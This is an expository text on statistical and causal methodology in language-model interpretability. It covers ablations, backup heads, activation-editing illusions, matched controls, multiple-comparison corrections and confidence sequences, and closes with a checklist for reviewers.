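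Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the MLP failed to find relevant structure, because it flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they had seen DAS reach about 85% in another model. They point out that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example understates the effect in GPT-2, where removing 46.7% of the average logit difference lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several heads normally share the name-order signal, so Makelov and colleagues have reason to consider this a large effect for one component.

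The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would make GPT2-XL replace one fact with another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the other answer, and would probably fail on any other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

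When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Like the other group, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. They also agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they regard these as facts about the geometry of a network's representations, not as illusions.

Researchers still disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. If the axes of the copying network's hidden layer are rotated, the supposedly illusory direction takes the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues concede this. For GPT-2, they rely on evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, which makes it reasonable to treat them as separate units.

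Whichever side is right, to show that the model ordinarily uses a direction, the analyst needs to know which components write to it and which read from it, as well as its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues checked this for their direction in the residual stream and found that the heads known to produce the name-order signal write to it.

A control for the procedure that finds the direction is also useful. *What Would Falsify It?* reports a direction that recovered a cue from a model's activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.95). Editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing along random directions with matching geometry. But when the same procedure fitted a direction to scrambled labels, edits of comparable size along that direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with the cue.

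### The best place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive idea that you can change a behaviour by editing the component responsible for it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model is much less likely to complete the sentence correctly. It then restores the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. To edit the facts, they used ROME, which changes one matrix in a chosen MLP layer to make the model give a particular false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

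If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in edit success each factor explained across the layers they tested:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
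| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because the last layer is a bad choice. Edits averaged above 96% success in every other tested layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so these high success rates are unlikely to be the only reason tracing predicted so little.

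They also tried changing the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the *right* answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing effects were then related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing effect.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction of the MLP's activity. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the intervention's success rate fell below 0.1%. An edit can thus create a new route to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact. This is acceptable when the purpose is to change the model, but it is a mistake to conclude from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

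Hase and colleagues point out that many studies check where a behaviour is located by editing the component thought to be responsible and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This doesn't show whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere. Anyone who uses steering or editing to support a claim about location should therefore try other locations too. Someone who only wants to change the behaviour can compare the edits directly and doesn't need to know where it is located.

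### When an ablation changes nothing

When an analyst ablates a head with a high attribution score, the output may stay the same because a backup head takes over. The unchanged output alone doesn't show whether the first head was important.

The argument against calling the head important is that removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour, so its importance by that test is zero. This is the test that matters to anyone who wants to shrink the model or disable the behaviour. Also, if analysts can always explain a failed prediction by suggesting that an unseen backup took over, they will never have to give up a claim about a high-scoring head.

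The case for "yes" is that the backup was idle until the analyst intervened. In the intact run, the first head supplied what later layers used. By ablating that head, the analyst measured a different network, in which the backup supplies it instead. Philosophers call this preemption. If one stone breaks a bottle just before a second would have hit it, the first stone caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken anyway.

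Experiments can at least establish whether the head made a net contribution to the output in the intact run. In the toy network used earlier to explain direct contributions, head A adds 4 to the logit difference, head E removes 3 of that 4, and everything else adds 2. A backup head, B, adds 1 only if A is missing. In a second network, E removes all 4, everything else adds 3, and B never responds. Both networks have a logit difference of 3, and in both, A has a direct contribution of 4 but ablating it alone has no effect.

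| Experiment | Change if B backs up A | Change if E erases A |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A and freeze all the other components | −4 | −4 |
| Ablate A and freeze only B | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B together | −1 | 0 |

The total and direct effects in the first two rows can't distinguish the networks. Freezing only the suspected backup does distinguish them, because it shows that 1 of A's 4 reached the output in the first network and none did in the second.

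Ablating A and B together gives the same numbers here only because B is idle in ordinary runs. If B normally contributed something, ablating both would remove that too, so the analyst should also check B's contribution in the intact run. Sometimes both heads are active and either would be enough, in which case there is no good reason to credit one over the other.

Freezing a backup can also mislead, because the model may never produce a state in which B is inactive and A is missing. Ordinary variation between inputs can provide a second test. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token, so the backup may hardly respond on some tokens. If A normally produces the effect, ablating it should lower the output on those tokens without any freezing.

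A null result can also mean that the test was too weak. *What Would Falsify It?* takes a negative result to mean only "not established" for the intervention, location, strength and output measure that the researcher used. The output measure can hide an effect. When a model always writes its most probable next word, an intervention can change every probability without changing the text, so an analyst who compares only the text will record an effect of zero.

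If a backup head, B, is responsible for the null result, the attribution and intervention results for A are each partly right, and which one to use depends on the analyst's goal. Disabling the behaviour requires removing both heads, but monitoring it in ordinary use means watching A, because B is idle until A fails.

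## Controls, statistics and the wording of the claim

A drop in the output after a well-designed ablation doesn't by itself show that the ablated components matter more than others. The analyst chose them for their high scores, so part of the drop may be due to chance and disappear on new prompts, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 components. Altering almost any part of the model may also hurt its performance, as Pinier and colleagues found when they removed random heads from Llama-3.1-70B.

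### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang set each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to zero in turn while the model copied a sequence. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth.

Huang began by auditing existing code for head ablation and found that it didn't ablate heads. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces 64 numbers. The layer puts all 768 side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them before they enter the residual stream. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number already contained contributions from all 12 heads. A correct ablation sets the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the mixing.

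Across the 144 heads, the effects of the faulty and the correct ablation had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty version runs without errors and changes the logits, so it appears to work. Huang's code now starts with automatic tests that check that the ablation zeroes the intended numbers, leaves the others unchanged and has no effect once removed.

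Huang then compared two output measures, accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer. GPT-2 small copies the right word on 99.5% of prompts, so an ablation can make it much less confident without changing its accuracy. Its accuracy on simple addition, Huang's comparison task, is 0%, so no ablation can lower it. Log-probability can change on both tasks. It averages −0.83 nats (natural-log units) for copying and −7.44 for addition, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

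To choose heads, Huang split 200 copying prompts in half and found the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on one half. These are the results on the other half:

| Heads set to zero, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A drop of 0.412 nats reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads did as much damage, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. But Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the study doesn't show how much copying depends on the five as a group.

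The chosen heads were also almost certain to come out ahead in this comparison. Huang had ranked heads by their measured effects, and the two halves gave almost the same ranking, so the top five from one half were bound to do well on the other. The same comparison is a much harder test for heads chosen by an attribution score, which may not predict effects at all.

The final check was whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum, by about 0.27 nats. The effects on the two tasks differed by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads, but about 8% of random draws showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. In that run, ablating the five heads still had a larger effect than ablating random or same-layer heads, but the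 difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

These heads therefore matter more than most, but there is no reliable evidence that they matter especially for copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost all later computation. Addition is also a poor comparison task for a model that can't add, because a head that only makes numbers more likely would still change the log-probability of the right sum. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did pass this check (0.492 nats against 0.023, p = 0.001), though Huang didn't repeat the check on that model with more prompts.

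The main experiment took less than four minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. The controls needed no extra runs, because Huang had already measured every head.

### Choose on some prompts, test on others

If an analyst chooses components and measures their effects on the same prompts, the chance variation that helps a component get selected also inflates its measured effect. To avoid this, the analyst can set some prompts aside before computing any scores, then measure the effects on those prompts.

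*ObserverBench* (2026) describes a good four-step procedure, which the researchers fixed beforehand. They ranked a model's 784 heads by how much attention each paid to the relevant item rather than to distractors. They then ablated the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts and used the results to select eight heads from six layers. Finally, they compared these eight with matched controls on another 256 prompts, and the chosen heads mattered much more. The researchers used attention only to narrow the search, and their evidence that the heads were important came from the final comparison.

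If an analyst gets a disappointing result, changes the method and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection and no longer provide an independent test. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore allows only one analysis of the test prompts, after the method, controls and decision rule have been settled.

Huang's two halves used the same template and word list. Such a split guards against chance results, but it can't show whether a head matters only for one wording. Munigety's name latents, for example, lost about half their effect when the prompts were reworded. Holding out whole templates as well as individual prompts is therefore safer.

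Readers also need to be able to reproduce the list. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports that repeating the selection of ten heads in a Qwen model, as the paper describes it, recovered only three of them. The original list came from an earlier labelling program and a different reference layer. The paper also records two experiments that the researchers had to discard because the ablation had silently stopped working, which makes an important head look unimportant. In one of them, the function that checked the ablation had switched it off.

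Even the rule for breaking ties can matter. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, many heads had identical scores, and a fixed rule for choosing among them made the top-ten lists of two versions of a model look similar. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, equivalent to sharing roughly half a head out of ten.

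### Matched controls

A control should share everything with the chosen components except the property the claim is about. Different claims therefore need different controls:

| Claim | What else could explain the effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| These heads matter more than others | Removing any heads does damage | The same number of random heads |
| They matter because of what they do, not where they are | Some layers affect everything after them | Other heads from the same layers |
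| They matter for this behaviour | They matter for all text | The same ablation on other tasks |
| They carry a particular piece of information | Any unfamiliar activation changes the output | An activation from a prompt with different information |
| The model uses this direction | The search finds an effective direction for any labels | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

Random heads are often a weak control. If a score favours early layers, and early layers matter for everything, the chosen heads will beat random ones even if the score doesn't distinguish between early heads. Huang's same-layer controls address this by replacing each chosen head with an unchosen one from its layer. For a claim about particular information, *What Would Falsify It?* also matches components by their general importance to the model, in addition to layer and kind.

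The analyst should select the controls without looking at their effects on the task, because picking controls already seen to do little damage can make any list look good. *ObserverBench* matched heads within the same layer by their attention and the size of their output.

With random controls, a p-value is easy to compute. If k of B control draws do at least as much damage as the chosen set,

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

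Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, and 1,000 draws can't give a value below about 0.001.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a strict measure of specificity, the damage to the task in question minus the largest damage to any other task. Subtracting the average damage to the other tasks would be less strict, because that average can be low even when a head is important for some of them.

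### Correct for the number of comparisons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict which photographs were emotional. A scan measures many spots, and the standard analysis at the time didn't correct for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems.

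If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for some behaviour, an analyst who tests each one at the 5% level will still find about seven significant heads. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Getting a p-value that low with random controls takes nearly 2,900 draws, so Huang's 1,000 draws would not have been enough to test every head separately.

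The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported instead of trying to prevent every one. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / K) × 0.05

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones.

Testing on held-out prompts reduces the problem. An analyst who chooses five heads on one set of prompts and tests each on another set needs to correct for only five tests instead of 144, and a single test of the whole group needs no correction. But the count should include every output measure, layer and group size the analyst tried on the test prompts, including any left out of the paper. Correction also doesn't fix exaggerated effect sizes, which have to be estimated again on new data.

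### Compare with a randomised network

Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods give plausible results even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised copies of it. The p-value is calculated with the formula for random controls, but k is now the number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one.

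One test compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 20 randomised models. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A randomised network still passes on information about which words it received, so a probe can pick out a word like "terrible" even if the network hasn't been trained.

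With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is too large to be significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would require at least 239 randomised networks.

Comparison with a randomised network is most useful for claims about association, such as that a latent responds to names. It is less useful for a claim that ablating certain heads damages copying, because a randomised network can't copy. If gradient scores predicted ablation effects equally well in a randomised network, that would not discredit them, because a gradient describes how any network responds to small changes. Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing such a test a very low bar.

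### Stopping a test early

Researchers often check the results while an experiment is running and stop when the results look convincing. This produces more false findings than the stated error rate implies. If the true effect is zero and an analyst runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of prompts, at least one test will be significant about 19% of the time.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with a 95% probability that *all* the intervals contain the true average. The analyst can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

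For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version puts this margin on either side of the average after n runs:

margin = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Each δₙ is the probability of error allowed at that look, and they add up to 0.05. After 100 runs, the margin is 0.26. It would have been 0.14 if the analyst had committed to exactly 100 runs and looked only once.

A version based on betting is much more precise when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and uses the scores so far to bet on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The analyst can therefore rule out any m for which the gambler reaches 20 coins.

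Asiaee tested both versions on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by copying a circuit's activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

A circuit of three Name Mover Heads passed the same threshold after 110 pairs. Restoring heads tests sufficiency and removing them tests necessity, so this result is compatible with the finding that knocking out the three Name Mover Heads reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Even when a confidence sequence makes an estimate trustworthy, the estimate may measure the wrong quantity for the claim. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 1 as 1, so a circuit that greatly exaggerates the behaviour on some prompts gets a perfect score on them.

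Confidence sequences don't remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons. An analyst who scans 144 heads can use a significance level of 0.05/144 instead of 0.05 for each head. Asiaee asks researchers who don't make this correction to state that their intervals are optimistic because they selected the components first.

### A ladder of claims

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. If a layer's activations predict when a model refuses a request, a researcher may write that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

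Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know whether the answer holds for other prompts, and which other components to freeze when one of them may act as a backup.

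For work with attribution scores, Huang's five levels are more useful:

| Level | Evidence needed | A sentence that may be written |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The component's activity goes with the behaviour on new inputs, more than in randomised networks | "This latent is more active when the answer is a name." |
| Decodability | A probe predicts the property on new inputs better than probes trained on scrambled labels or randomised networks | "A linear probe can read the name from layer 9." |
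| Intervention effect | Altering the component changes the output on held-out prompts more than altering matched controls | "Zeroing one of these heads lowers the log-probability of the copied word by 0.41 nats on average, against 0.05 for others in the same layers." |
| Specific contribution | The effect is larger than on other tasks the model can do, by more than for controls, and survives rewording | "Ablating these heads harms copying more than the other tasks we tested." |
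| Mechanistic role | Experiments show what the component reads, what it writes and which later components use it | "Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that already occurs in the text." |

An attribution score supports a claim about what it measures, such as "this head makes the largest direct contribution in the unaltered model" or "the gradient predicts a large drop". Agreement with a second attribution method doesn't justify a stronger claim, since both methods may share the same error.

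Strong evidence at several levels can still fall short of the last one. Quirke describes five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for arithmetic with clock times. Setting them to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these problems and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. Probes could read the kind of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. These results suggest that the leading head signals whether to add or subtract, but they do not establish it.

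Quirke tested that idea by copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209 nats, but copying the activation from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something broader about the prompt than an instruction to add.

Quirke ran this test on heads in three models, and none of the heads passed. This doesn't prove that no head carries such an instruction, because Quirke had no known example in these models to check whether the method would detect one.

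### Two overclaims, rewritten

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be understood as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it doesn't mean half the findings are wrong. But a reader who takes those verbs literally will infer more than the experiment justifies.

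Someone might write this about the indirect-object task:

> The Name Mover Heads are the most important heads for choosing the right name, because they contribute most to it.

The sentence infers importance from a score and doesn't mention any alteration. A better version would be:

In unaltered GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 push most strongly towards the right name. Replacing the outputs of all three with their averages over three-name sentences lowers the mean logit difference by 5%.

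Huang's results could lead to a different overclaim:

> We identified the five heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy repeated sequences.

"The five heads" implies that there are no others, and "uses to copy" describes a mechanism that nobody tested. The evidence supports this:

> We chose five heads using one set of copying prompts. On new prompts from the same template, zeroing one of them lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. Zeroing them also makes correct answers to addition problems less likely, and we found no reliable evidence that they matter especially for copying.

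The rewritten versions are longer, but another researcher could check every part of them.

### Checklist for a reviewer

- Does the claim name the components, the alteration, the output measure and the inputs?
- Did the researchers verify that their code alters the intended component, and that the alteration stays active throughout the run?
- Does the selection procedure in the paper reproduce the published list, including the way it breaks ties?
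- Did they choose and test the components on different prompts, and analyse the test prompts only once?
- Did the chosen components beat controls of the same number and kind, from the same layers?
- Could the output measure have shown a change, or was accuracy already close to 0% or 100%?
- How many components, measures and settings did they try, and did they correct for that number?
- Did they fix the number of prompts in advance or use a method that permits early stopping?
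- Does the effect survive new templates and a different replacement value?
- If the claim is about one behaviour, did they measure the damage to other tasks that the model can do?
- Do the verbs in the title and abstract match the level of evidence?
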